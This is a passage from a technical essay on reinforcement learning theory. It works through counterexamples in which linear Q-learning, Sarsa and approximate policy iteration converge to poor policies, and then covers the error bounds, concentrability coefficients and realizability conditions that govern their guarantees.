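- the step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite, and the target network adapts faster than the main parameters.

The main theorem covers every run in which the parameters stay bounded. In these runs, the parameters converge with probability 1 to a set in which a solution of the differential inclusion can stay forever. Any point in the set can be reached from any other by following solutions and making arbitrarily small jumps between them. The simplest such set is a single resting point, but the theorem also allows more complicated ones, such as a cycle.

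A resting point can be a landmark inside its own region, where the learner keeps one policy. It can also lie on a boundary if the directions on both sides point towards the boundary. The learner then slides along the boundary until the two directions cancel, and continues to switch between the two policies after that. Some resting points are unstable, meaning that solutions can start arbitrarily close to them and still move away. A noisy learner is unlikely to stay at one.

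The length of the replay memory, the refresh rate of the target network and the exact step-size schedule do not change the set of points where a learner can end up. Tuning them may change how often it reaches each point, but cannot remove a bad one. Choosing between Q-learning and Sarsa can change the set. Gopalan and Thoppe show a problem in which Sarsa slides to a point on a boundary, while Q-learning has no such point there and moves on to a landmark.

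When the action values are stored in a table, the greedy regions and the jumps between them still exist, but every permitted direction reduces the largest error in the action values. This error falls at least as fast as e^(−p(1−γ)t), where p is a lower bound on how often the agent visits any state-action pair. Tabular Q-learning can therefore settle only at the optimal values. No comparable measure of progress is available for linear approximation in general.

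### One start and three ends

Gopalan and Thoppe's main example is the two-state problem in which three runs of a linear deep Q-network started with the optimal policy and each ended differently. The discount factor is 0.9 and ε is 0.05. The first of the two features is the optimal action value, so θ = (1, 0) gives the optimal values.

The published transition probabilities, rewards and features are enough to calculate the following figures. Each policy is given by its actions in states 1 and 2.

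| Greedy policy | True values of states 1 and 2 | Landmark | Greedy policy at the landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2.58, 1.91 | (1, 0) | 2, 1 |
| 2, 2 | 0.39, −0.55 | (0.23, −0.59) | 2, 2 |
| 1, 1 | −1.34, −1.52 | (−0.61, −0.14) | 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | −2.38, −2.76 | (−1.18, 0.69) | 1, 1 |

All four policies are representable. The optimal and second-best policies each have their landmark in their own region, and one run ended at each of these landmarks. The other two policies each have their landmark in the other's region, so updates push a learner near the boundary between those regions back toward it from either side, and the third run ended at that boundary.

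Starting in the optimal policy's region did not keep the learner there. Even without noise, some solutions that begin in that region leave it. The experiment's step size also started at 2 and fell as 2/n, so a few early transitions could move the parameters a long way.

At the landmark of the second-best policy, the estimates for actions 1 and 2 in state 2 are −0.56 and 0.46. Their true values under this policy are −0.11 and −0.55, so the estimates rank the actions in the wrong order. Ranking them correctly would make the policy optimal. The approximator can represent the correct ranking, but fitting it to data generated by the current policy reverses the order. Gopalan and Thoppe point out that the resting point is not even locally optimal, because a neighbouring region has a better policy.

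The run that oscillated did worse. The two directions cancel at about θ = (−1.07, 0.20) when the learner spends about 89% of its updates with policy 1, 2 and 11% with policy 1, 1. These are the two worst of the four policies, and the learner mostly uses the worse one. At this point both actions in state 2 have an estimate of −1.70, although the choice between them makes a real difference to the return. This is a discouraging answer to Sutton's question, because the parameters converge even though the learner chatters far from any good policy.

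Three runs are too few to show how often each end occurs. The three ends and one unstable point follow from a direct calculation, but Gopalan and Thoppe do not formally prove that these four are the only possible limits.

### A problem in which every landmark favours the worst policy

In a second problem with two states and two actions, linear Q-learning always ends at the worst of the four deterministic policies. The discount factor is 0.75 and ε is 0.1. The same calculation gives these figures:

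| Greedy policy | True values of states 1 and 2 | Landmark | Greedy policy at the landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −0.34, 0.72 | (−0.56, 0.10) | 2, 1 |
| 1, 2 | −0.56, 0.38 | (−0.85, 0.17) | 2, 1 |
| 2, 2 | −4.16, −1.28 | (−3.19, −1.72) | 2, 1 |
| 2, 1 | −4.36, −1.86 | (−2.05, −2.75) | 2, 1 |

Whichever policy is greedy, the learner moves toward a point in the region of policy 2, 1. The worst-case problem has the same structure, but this one adds discounting, continuing interaction and bootstrapped updates. The agent visits every state-action pair repeatedly, so missing data does not cause the failure.

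At the final landmark, Q-learning estimates the values of actions 1 and 2 in state 1 as −4.63 and −3.78. Their true values under the final policy are −2.66 and −4.36, so exact evaluation would have led to an immediate switch to action 1. Unlike in the first problem, the two features cannot represent the optimal values exactly. They can still represent the optimal policy, which is greedy for θ = (−0.1, −1), for example. Checking only whether the approximator can represent a good policy would therefore not reveal this failure.

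### What bounded parameters guarantee

Many convergence results for Sarsa and Q-learning, including Gordon's from 2000, concern the size of the parameters. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues proved how fast a version of linear Sarsa reaches a bounded region. This version projects its parameters back into a fixed ball whenever they leave it, and the region is much smaller than the ball if the rewards are not too large. Their analysis requires a policy that changes smoothly with the estimates, such as softmax, so it does not cover ε-greedy exploration.

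Such a bound on the distance from zero is useful against divergence, but it cannot exclude any representable policy. Greedy regions are cones that start at zero, so every ball around zero, however small, contains parameters from every non-empty region. In the first two-state problem, all three endpoints lie within 1.1 of zero, and the optimal one is not the closest to zero.

A region around some other point excludes a policy only if the region is small enough to miss that policy's cone. Learning anything about the return would require knowing which cones the region intersects and how good their policies are, and the theory of bounded regions does not establish this.

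Work on Q-learning has the same gap. The algorithm's expected update is zero only at solutions of the projected Bellman equation, so without a solution it has nothing to converge to. In *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, Meyn reports that a solution exists if the approximation is linear and the training policy is a form of ε-greedy with sufficiently small ε. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) report that the parameters also stay bounded under a smoothed policy of this kind. Neither result shows that the solution is unique, and Mehta and Meyn give an example in which it is not, even though the features can represent the true values. This example also supports the conclusion of the three-run experiment.

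One could avoid the jumps by collecting the data with a fixed policy, independent of the estimates. In *Does DQN Learn?*, the slides for a talk on their analysis, Thoppe and Gopalan list convergence results for this case, but add that the quality of the limit depends on the chosen policy. The results also need further conditions, for instance that the fixed policy is close to optimal, in which case there is less left to learn. Some such condition is necessary, because Mehta and Meyn have a one-dimensional example in which the projected Bellman equation has no solution under a fixed policy.

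*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) presents a convergence proof for an iterative procedure that trains neural networks with ε-greedy exploration, where ε decreases over time. The first two-state problem shows that decreasing ε is not sufficient on its own. At ε = 0, the second-best policy's landmark moves to about (−0.72, −3.43), which is still in that policy's region. The estimates for the two actions that the policy takes are now exact, so the visit-weighted error is zero. But the estimate for the better action in state 2, which the policy no longer takes, is −7.15 instead of −0.11, so the false comparison is more extreme than it was with more exploration. A convergence guarantee therefore also needs other conditions, for example on the initial parameters or the structure of the problem.

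### Evidence from deep networks

The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, because their regions are not cones and the expected update inside them is not linear. Gopalan and Thoppe regard their results as a reason to doubt that these methods are reliable with more complicated approximators, but this is an extrapolation.

Thoppe and Gopalan cite a 2024 study by Patterson and colleagues, who observed rare catastrophic failures of deep Q-networks in nearly every domain they tested. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, some agents flew away and collected enormous negative rewards. In Cliff World, some stayed in a corner forever and others learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Settling on a poor policy in some runs would produce this pattern of mostly good results with a few very bad ones, but so would several other problems, including unstable optimisation. The final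 returns alone are not enough to identify the cause. Restarting failed agents from slightly perturbed parameters, to see whether they return to the same policy, would help.

Policy churn, the rapid change of greedy actions that Schaul and colleagues observed during training, is easier to measure. It looks like large-scale chattering and is not specific to one algorithm or environment. However, they do not attribute it to oscillation, and their experiments suggest that it comes from the way deep networks learn.

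Greedy regions help explain why the two are hard to tell apart. If two actions have nearly equal estimates in many states, the parameters lie close to many boundaries, and any small update will change the greedy action in some of these states. This happens whether or not the average updates push the parameters back towards a boundary. A high rate of churn can therefore occur when the policy is still improving, when it is switching harmlessly between equally good actions, or when the parameters are at a sliding point between two bad policies.

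To distinguish these cases, one has to compare the true returns of the actions that alternate as the greedy choice, for instance by running each from the same state and then following a fixed policy. The switching in Pong evidently did little harm, but in the two-state problem, always choosing action 2 instead of action 1 in state 2 lowers that state's value from −1.52 to −2.76.

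## Which guarantees the counterexamples rule out

A single counterexample refutes the claim that an algorithm has some property for every problem and every approximator in a class. State aggregation is a special case of linear approximation, so the worst-case problem also refutes any such claim about approximate policy iteration with linear approximators in general.

The claim may still be true of a different algorithm, which is why Young and Sutton needed a separate proof for approximate value iteration. It may also be true of a narrower class, such as approximators that give B and E separate values, or of most problems that people want to solve, because a single exception doesn't show how common exceptions are.

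A single counterexample refutes only the bounds smaller than its loss. The original worst-case problem has a loss of 2, so it refutes the claim that the loss never exceeds 1, but not the claim that it never exceeds 10. Refuting every fixed bound requires a family of problems with ever larger losses, such as the scaled version with a loss of M.

### Seven guarantees

Someone who says an algorithm "works" could mean any of at least seven different guarantees. Except in the first row, the examples in the table concern approximate policy iteration.

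| Guarantee | Meaning | Example that refutes it | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded estimates | The parameters stay within a finite distance of zero | Temporal-difference learning on the two-state chain, with equal sampling of both states | Linear Sarsa with ε-greedy exploration; linear Q-learning with a suitably smoothed policy |
| Existence | There is at least one fixed point | Oscillating problem | Policies that change continuously with the estimates |
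| Uniqueness | There is at most one fixed point | Problem with two fixed points | Policies that respond only weakly to the estimates |
| Convergence | Estimates and policy settle from every start | Oscillating problem | Aggregation with fixed weights |
| Near-best limit | The final return is within a fixed distance of the best representable policy's return | Scaled worst-case problem | Tabular values with enough exploration |
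| No loss against the start | The final return is at least that of the starting policy | Worst-case problem, started with always right | Exact evaluation in every state |
| Loss bounded by on-policy error | A small visit-weighted error implies a small loss | Scaled worst-case problem | Only with further conditions, such as a bound on the error in every state |

In the worst-case problem, approximate policy iteration has bounded estimates and converges to its only fixed point from every starting point, but it still ends at the worse policy. So even proving that the estimates are bounded and that the algorithm converges to a unique fixed point would not guarantee good performance.

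### What secures stable estimates

For approximate policy iteration with complete returns, boundedness is almost automatic, because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies and each has its own fit. With bootstrapping, the parameters can become unbounded. They stay bounded in linear Sarsa because the matrix A_π is positive definite in every greedy region, so the expected update pulls very large parameters back towards zero. Gopalan and Thoppe point out that this need not be true for Q-learning.

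Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, build on a 2024 result by Meyn. They keep Q-learning's update rule and bound the parameters by changing how the agent explores. With probability ε the agent acts at random, and otherwise it follows a softmax policy, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its estimated value. Once the parameter vector is longer than 1, the softmax divides the estimates by the vector's length, so the policy does not become greedier just because the parameters grow. If ε is small enough and the softmax sharp enough, the expected squared length of the parameter vector is at most a constant plus a term that vanishes over time. They prove convergence to the optimal values for tabular Q-learning with a similar policy, but for linear approximation they prove only this bound.

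The oscillating problem has no fixed point because the greedy response to a policy jumps from always right to always left as ρ passes ½, so it never equals ρ. A softmax response falls continuously as ρ rises, so it must equal ρ somewhere, in this case at ρ = ½. De Farias and Van Roy proved that a fixed point exists for a version of approximate value iteration with continuous policies, and Perkins and Pendrith did the same for Q-learning and Sarsa. Both proofs use Brouwer's theorem, by which every continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point.

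Continuity does not make the fixed point unique. In the problem with two fixed points, left's apparent lead is 1 − 4ρ, so a softmax policy with sharpness κ replies with

new ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(κ(1 − 4ρ)))

For κ = 5 there are three fixed points, at about 0.008, about 0.17 and just below 1. For κ = 0.5, each round at least halves the distance between any two policies, so there is only one fixed point, at about 0.72. The policy converges to this point from every start, but its return there is 1.44 instead of 2. Perkins and Precup proved a general result of this kind in 2003, under conditions that Young and Sutton call fairly restrictive.

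Changing the evaluation step can also secure convergence. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) traces the oscillations of temporal-difference methods to a loss of monotonicity, meaning that higher estimates for the next states can lead to lower updated estimates elsewhere. Its aggregation method averages the Bellman equations of the states in a group, using weights that do not depend on the policy. This produces a smaller Markov decision process, on which exact policy iteration converges.

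But it does not have to converge to a good policy. In the worst-case problem, let b be the weight of B in its group with E, and let c be the weight of C in its group with D. The shared values x (for B and E) and y (for C and D) then satisfy

x = b(1 + y) + 3(1 − b)

y = c(x − 1) − (1 − c)

Left's lead is therefore x − y = 1 + (1 − c)x. If b and c are both 1, the aggregated episode never ends. For all other weights, x = 3(1 − b)/(1 − bc), which is never negative, so the lead is at least 1 and the method reliably converges to the worse policy. Bertsekas notes that when aggregation gives poor results, the cause is easy to find. Here, the groups are too coarse.

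*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* describes the limit of linear Q-learning under a fixed training policy as the fixed point of a Bellman-like operator. This description of the limit does not determine the return of the greedy policy derived from it.

### Three guarantees about the return

The best representable policy is a fair standard because no method that acts greedily on its estimates can do better. In the worst-case problem this policy is optimal, so limits on what the approximator can represent do not explain the poor result. In the scaled version, the best representable policy has a return of M and the final policy has a return of 0, so no constant can bound the gap for every M.

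A much weaker guarantee is that the final policy is no worse than the starting one. An algorithm that never changes its policy meets this requirement, and so does exact policy iteration, since no round lowers any value. Approximate policy iteration does not, even under conditions that look ideal. If it starts the worst-case problem with the optimal policy, the approximator can represent that policy and evaluates it with zero on-policy error, yet the next step replaces it with the worse one. Gopalan and Thoppe asked whether methods like the deep Q-network would, given enough data, at least improve on their initial policy, and answered no. Two of their three runs started from the optimal policy and ended with a worse one.

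A bound on the loss in terms of the on-policy error would be especially useful, because the designer can estimate this error from the agent's own experience. Such a bound would have the form

loss ≤ g(visit-weighted error)

for some function g. In the scaled worst-case problem the error is zero and the loss is M, so g(0) would have to be at least M for every M. No finite number satisfies this. Adding up the errors of all rounds does not help, because they are all zero if the algorithm starts with a deterministic policy.

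Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, find the same assumption in many methods that change only the evaluation step. Following Bertsekas, they call the idea that more accurate values yield better policies "plausible but far from self-evident". The worst-case problem shows that it also matters where the values are accurate. The largest error over all states is M + 1 under both deterministic policies, so this error does grow with the loss, and the problem does not rule out a bound that uses it.

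### More data, better features, smaller steps and full returns

More data cannot solve the worst-case problem, because approximate policy iteration already uses exact returns there. Eshwar and colleagues note more generally that approximation errors can corrupt policy updates even with a known model or infinite data. More data removes noise, which is enough for some algorithms. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) proves convergence for a form of policy iteration whose evaluations contain fresh, zero-mean Gaussian noise with variance that vanishes over the iterations. But in the worst-case problem, every evaluation of the policy that always goes right gives an estimate for B that is too high by exactly 3.

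Another idea is to use features that can represent the optimal values exactly. The worst-case problem does not refute this idea, because its approximator cannot represent them. If every policy also has a unique best fit, such features help in one respect by making the optimal policy a fixed point, which it is not in the worst-case problem. Evaluating the optimal policy then gives the optimal values, and greedification leaves the policy unchanged.

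However, worse policies can be fixed points too, and a noisy learner can move to one of them. This happened in Gopalan and Thoppe's two-state problem, even though its features can represent the optimal action values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this condition, called realizability, as provably insufficient for value-based methods without further assumptions. A much stronger condition would be sufficient for approximate policy iteration, namely that the approximator can represent the exact values of every policy and the best fit is always unique. Every evaluation would then be exact, and the method would become ordinary policy iteration. Eshwar and colleagues note that some proofs for policy-optimisation methods assume that the function class contains every policy's action values.

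Gradual updates stop the oscillation, but the policy can still move in the wrong direction, as the actor-critic experiments showed. In the worst-case problem, a step that lowers ρ, the probability of going right, by δ lowers the expected return by 2δ. Halving the step size halves the loss per step but doubles the number of steps, so the total loss in moving from always right to always left is still 2.

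The remaining escape, using complete returns instead of bootstrapping, works or fails depending on how the algorithm uses the returns. If they serve as targets for a shared value estimate, as in approximate policy iteration or an actor-critic with a Monte Carlo critic, the failure remains. Monte Carlo policy gradient, also called REINFORCE, has no such estimate. It changes the probability of each action directly, in proportion to the return that followed. With a softmax policy in A, the expected change in the preference for right over left is proportional to

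2ρ(1 − ρ)

This is positive for every mixed policy, so the agent moves towards the optimal policy. The shared value of B and E does not affect this.

Young and Sutton explain that this method follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected return. The best representable policy maximises that return, so it is always a resting point, and the method cannot cycle if its steps decrease suitably. Pendrith and McGarity showed in 1998 that the best policy can stop being a resting point if a temporal-difference critic supplies the gradient. The same can happen with a critic that learns from complete returns, as the worst-case problem shows.

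This does not generally guarantee convergence to a near-optimal policy, because the method can stop at a local optimum. It can also be slow. The expression above is 0.5 at ρ = ½ but only about 0.002 at ρ = 0.001, so an agent that almost always goes left takes a long time to change its behavior. Another drawback is that complete returns have high variance.

### Do the examples matter in practice?

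A practitioner might object that these problems are contrived, with rewards and groups chosen to make the algorithm fail, while value-based methods have succeeded on problems with far more states. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) lists checkers, backgammon and chess among their remarkable successes. Bertsekas adds AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level in chess and Go. He regards it as a straightforward implementation of approximate policy iteration. He also reports that the theoretical error bounds are often too pessimistic, because a few rounds usually achieve most of the eventual improvement.

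*Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* points out that a class of functions that contains no accurate value function may still contain one whose greedy policy is optimal. Accurate values are therefore not necessary for a good policy, and the worst-case problem shows that zero on-policy error is not sufficient for one.

*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) is the most direct recent statement of the optimistic view. It reports rules for choosing the learning rate, the batch size and the number of updates per new observation, and finds that temporal-difference methods behave predictably at larger scales, contrary to what it calls "community lore". Such rules would be hard to find if training regularly led to arbitrary results. But an algorithm can predictably reach a bad policy, as Q-learning and both actor-critics did in the worst-case problem with shared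 values.

*Q-learning is not yet scalable* observes that most current real-world successes of reinforcement learning come from on-policy algorithms, which makes them weak evidence for Q-learning. A related post, *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025), attributes scalability problems to temporal-difference learning and proposes a divide-and-conquer method for long tasks. In the five-state problems, however, approximate policy iteration fails even with on-policy weights, so whether learning is on-policy matters less there than whether the algorithm improves its policy using estimates for states it rarely visits.

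AlphaZero is also imperfect evidence for one-step greedification, because it searches many moves ahead. In the worst-case problem, looking two steps ahead makes left appear to be worth 1 + (3ρ − 1) and right −1 + 3ρ, so left still leads by 1. Looking three steps ahead reaches the end of the episode and corrects the error, because it gives the true totals of 0 for left and 2 for right. But the required depth depends on the problem, and Eshwar and colleagues cite a 2021 result that value estimates can diverge unless the lookahead exceeds a problem-dependent threshold.

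Failures in large networks are equally hard to attribute. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that deeper and wider networks consistently lowered the scores of the deep Q-network and an improved version of it, Rainbow. PPO's scores also fell, even though it adjusts its policy by gradient steps instead of greedification. This suggests a general difficulty in training large networks, so the result is not evidence that the five-state mechanism is common.

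*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* denies that its two-state divergence example is contrived ("This is not a pathological construction") and applies the warning to models of economic choice. In that example, though, the estimates grow without bound rather than converge to a bad limit.

The bad limit in the worst-case problem does not depend on finely tuned rewards. If each of the four nonzero rewards changes by less than half a unit, right is still optimal and left is still the greedy choice for every ρ. If the groups stay the same and these four rewards are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the signs of the two middle rewards determine how approximate policy iteration behaves. It oscillates in a quarter of the problems, has two fixed points in another quarter, and makes the same choice from every start in the remaining half. That choice is the worse one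 in one sixth of these cases, or one twelfth of all problems. The groups are still hand-picked, so one twelfth is not an estimate for practical problems.

No source here gives a comparable estimate for realistic tasks, and the list of successes cannot provide one. *Learning to Play* reports that after the deep Q-network's first good results, researchers ran experiments to find out when training converges, which led them to develop many further techniques. Today's successful systems therefore result partly from a search for settings that work. Their success is a good reason to use those settings on similar tasks, but a weaker reason to expect success on a new kind of task. Gopalan and Thoppe conclude that practitioners must expect unreliable behaviour unless their problem has favourable structure.

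The stronger reply to the objection is that, even if failures are rare, a method without a guarantee offers no general test for recognising them. Bertsekas writes that the policies in an oscillation need not be good and that there is "often no way to verify" how they compare with the optimal policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes function approximation as the practical way to move from small problems to large ones, and nobody can compute the optimal policy for large problems to make that comparison.

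This reply is convincing for the near-best limit, but less so for losses relative to the starting policy. A designer who can run both policies safely and often enough can detect a decline by comparing their returns. In the worst-case problem, anyone who had recorded the starting policy's return would see that the return had dropped from 2 to 0. If training instead starts with always left, the return and the on-policy error are both zero in every round, so the designer cannot tell from these numbers that a return of 2 is available.

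## Error bounds that survive, and limits on every algorithm

The scaled worst-case problem refutes every bound on the loss that uses only the on-policy error. It doesn't refute bounds that also count errors in states the current policy avoids. Such bounds exist, and they show what approximate policy iteration would need to be reliable. More recent theorems show that some of these requirements apply to every learning algorithm.

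### A bound on the largest error

Suppose the discount factor γ is below 1 and every round of evaluation is within e of the true value in every state. In the long run, the loss of approximate policy iteration is then at most

2γe / (1 − γ)²

from any starting state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave this bound in 1996. The proof has three steps:

1. Greedification ranks actions by their reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Each of these sums is wrong by at most γe, so an action that looks best is worse than any other by at most 2γe.
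2. The new policy can make such a mistake at every step. Compared with the old policy, it therefore loses at most 2γe(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γe/(1 − γ). With e = 0, this is the familiar result that no value falls.
3. Let L be the old policy's largest loss compared with the optimal policy. An agent that takes the optimal action once and then follows the old policy loses at most γL. Taking the new policy's action instead costs at most 2γe more. After that, the agent follows the new policy and not the old one, which by step 2 costs at most another 2γe/(1 − γ), discounted once.

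Adding these up gives

new L ≤ γL + 2γe + γ × 2γe/(1 − γ) = γL + 2γe/(1 − γ)

After many rounds, L is at most 2γe/(1 − γ) divided by 1 − γ, which is the bound.

The factor in front of e is 180 for γ = 0.9 and 19,800 for γ = 0.99. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, note that people commonly consider the bound too pessimistic for practice. But a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3, … shows that it cannot be improved for this algorithm. In each state above 1, the agent can move down one state without penalty or stay and incur a penalty. State 1 has no rewards or choices, so moving down is always optimal and every optimal value is 0. The penalty is 2γe in state 2, and each later penalty is 2γe plus γ times the previous one. For γ = 0.9 and e = 1, the penalties are 1.8, 3.42, 4.88, …, approaching 18.

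The loop starts with the policy that always moves. In each round, evaluation underestimates one state by e and overestimates the state above it by e. Staying in the upper state then looks as good as moving, and greedification wrongly chooses to stay. The next round corrects this mistake but makes a worse one a state further up. An agent that stays forever at a penalty of 18 per step loses 18/(1 − 0.9) = 180, as the bound allows.

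Scherrer and Lesner found that an agent can do much better by cycling through the last m policies. It takes its first action from the newest policy, its second from the one before, and so on, and starts again after m steps. The bound becomes

2γe / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ))

For large m this is close to 2γe/(1 − γ), or 18e instead of 180e for γ = 0.9. In the chain, each policy stays in a different state, so an agent that cycles through at least two of the policies incurs a penalty only once and then keeps moving. Approximate value iteration only has to return the periodic policy at the end of the run, whereas approximate policy iteration also has to evaluate it in every round. In *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, Lesner and Scherrer (2013) extended the idea to a broader family of algorithms and showed that the improved guarantee is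 also tight.

Cycling does not help in the worst-case problem. Every policy from the first round on goes left, so the cycle contains no better policy.

### Why the worst-case problem fits the bound

The five-state problem is undiscounted, so the formula gives no finite bound, but the first step of the proof still applies. The agent makes one decision, so it loses at most the overestimate of left plus the underestimate of right, which is at most 2e. When the agent always goes left, the estimate for C is −1 instead of 2, and the estimate for E is 0 instead of 3. The largest error, e, is therefore 3, and the gap of 2 between the two policies is within the bound of 6. The on-policy error is zero only because C and E have no weight in it.

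With a discount factor of 0.9, the full formula applies. Greedification still chooses left whatever the value of ρ, the probability of going right, and the agent loses 1.44. The largest error under the final policy is 2.9, so the bound allows a loss of up to 522. The theorem is correct here but gives the designer no useful information, since no return in this problem is larger than 3.

Minimising the largest error instead of the visit-weighted one still gives the wrong decision in the undiscounted problem. B and E have true values of 0 and 3, so their shared value is wrong by at least 1.5 in one of them. The same holds for C and D, with true values of 2 and −1. The best shared values are 1.5 for B and E and 0.5 for C and D, which leaves left ahead by 1. An error below 1 in every state would guarantee the right decision, but this approximator cannot achieve it.

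In the scaled version, the smallest possible value of e is (M + 1)/2. The one-decision bound of 2e then allows a loss of M + 1, and the actual loss is M, so the bound is nearly exact for this family.

In practice, learning algorithms give no control over the largest error. Munos (2003) points out in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* that most function approximators minimize a weighted squared error. Szepesvari and Munos say in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration* that requiring a good fit over the whole state space is unrealistic and unnecessary.

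### Average errors and concentrability

Munos therefore derived bounds that use weighted squared errors. They need a way to convert an average over one distribution of states into an average over another. Let μ(s) be the frequency of state s in the data, and d(s) the frequency with which some other policy visits it. If d(s) is at most K times μ(s) in every state, then

Σ_s d(s) × error(s)² ≤ K Σ_s μ(s) × error(s)²

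The concentrability coefficient K is the largest ratio d(s)/μ(s) that any policy can produce. It has to cover all policies because nobody knows in advance which ones the loop will go through. If some policy reaches a state that is missing from the data, K is infinite.

Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, quote a typical result. For squared errors it has the form

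average loss ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × ( √K × largest root-mean-square error of any round + a term that vanishes with more rounds )

The error here is the amount by which the estimates violate the current policy's Bellman equation. K is a weighted average, over future time steps, of the largest ratio that any sequence of policies up to each step can produce.

In the worst-case problem, an agent that always goes left never visits C or E, but the policy that always goes right does, so K is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. If the agent explores with ε = 0.05, it goes right with probability 0.025. C and E then appear in its data one fortieth as often as they would if it always went right, so K is 40.

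Evaluation gives B and E the value 3ρ and C and D the value 3ρ − 1, so the mean squared error over the states after A is 9ρ(1 − ρ), or about 0.22 for ρ = 0.025. The greedy policy is the worst one even though this error looks small next to true values of up to 3. Multiplying by K = 40 shows that the mean squared error along the right path can be up to 40 × 0.22 ≈ 8.8, which corresponds to an error of about 2.96. The actual error in C and E is 2.925.

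| Probability of going right | Mean squared error after A | K | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 0.025 | 0.22 | 40 | 8.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 1,000 | 9.0 |

With less exploration, the measured error falls towards zero, but K rises almost as fast, and their product approaches 9. An agent with a tiny training error is therefore no safer here than one with a large error. Unlike the on-policy error alone, the weighted bound reflects this.

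To use the bound, a designer has to know K. In the five-state problem, the exploration rate determines K because the agent makes only one decision. Random exploration makes K finite, but K can still be very large when reaching a state takes many decisions. If it takes ten specific choices between two actions, an ε-greedy agent whose greedy action is wrong each time makes all ten with probability 0.025¹⁰, so K can be as large as 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶.

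Farahmand and colleagues refined the weighted bounds by replacing the largest ratio with the root mean square of the ratio under the data distribution, so a large ratio in a few rare states raises the bound less. For a policy that ends up in one of N states, with data spread evenly over all of them, the largest ratio is N and the root mean square is √N. In the worst-case problem with ε = 0.05, C and E make up 2.5% of the data at their steps, so this refinement lowers the coefficient from 40 to √40, or about 6.3. The coefficient still grows without limit as exploration decreases. They also showed that the influence of an early round's error decays exponentially, so extra samples or a more powerful approximator help more in later rounds. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes (2014)* compares several variants of approximate policy iteration and shows that their guarantees involve different concentrability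 coefficients, each between 1 and infinity.

### What the approximator has to contain

Concentrability describes the data. A second group of conditions concerns the set of functions or policies the learner can choose from, called its class.

| Condition | Requirement | What it adds | Worst-case problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value realizability | The class contains the optimal value function | The correct values are among the candidates | Fails |
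| Bellman completeness | For every function in the class, the class also contains the result of one exact value-iteration update | The learner can fit every bootstrapped target exactly | Fails |
| Policy realizability | The class contains an optimal policy | The correct policy is among the candidates | Holds |
| Policy completeness | For every policy in the class, the class also contains its greedy improvement | The learner can represent every exact improvement step | Holds |

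The worst-case problem lacks both value realizability and Bellman completeness. If C and D have the value y, a value-iteration update gives B the target 1 + y and E the target 3. B and E share a value, which can match both targets only if y = 2.

Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly fits action values to targets computed from its previous estimates, using a fixed set of data. If Bellman completeness holds and the concentrability coefficient is finite, it finds a near-optimal policy using a number of samples that grows only polynomially with K, 1/(1 − γ), the inverse of the permitted loss, and the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states.

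However, adding functions to a class can break Bellman completeness. A class that contains only the optimal value function is complete, because the update leaves that function unchanged. If the designer adds another function, the class must also contain that function's update, the update of that update, and so on. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability (2022)* points out that a richer class can therefore violate completeness more severely. Enlarging a class never destroys realizability, so using a bigger network is a natural way to secure it, but the larger class may be further from complete.

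Policy completeness holds in the worst-case problem because going right is the better action in A whatever policy the agent follows, and the class contains the policy that always goes right. The exact improvement is therefore in the class, but approximate policy iteration doesn't find it with its shared estimates. Conservative policy iteration and policy search by dynamic programming both rely on policy completeness and can fail without it.

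### A faulty update or missing information

Approximate policy iteration fails in the worst-case problem even though it has all the transition probabilities and rewards. A learner that tried each path once would see returns of 0 and 2 and could choose correctly. The failure comes from how the update rule uses the available information. This kind of failure is limited to one rule or a family of similar rules, and a better rule can avoid it with the same data.

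Other failures affect every learner and occur when two problems produce the same data but require different actions. In the five-state example, suppose a learner receives only the records of an agent that always goes left. In a second version of the problem, the last reward on the right path is −3 instead of 3, so going right has a return of −4. Both versions produce identical records. A learner that chooses right with probability p has an expected loss of 2(1 − p) in the first version and 4p in the second, so its expected loss is at least 4/3 in one of them. More computation cannot lower this bound. The learner needs records from the right path or an assumption that excludes one of the versions.

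Statistical lower bounds extend this argument to large problems whose different versions produce data so similar, though not identical, that telling them apart takes an enormous number of samples. These worst-case bounds apply to the hardest problems in a family, and a typical task may be easier. But they show which combinations of assumptions can never support a general guarantee.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

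In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot collect more. In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that concentrability and value realizability are not enough for sample-efficient learning in this setting. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

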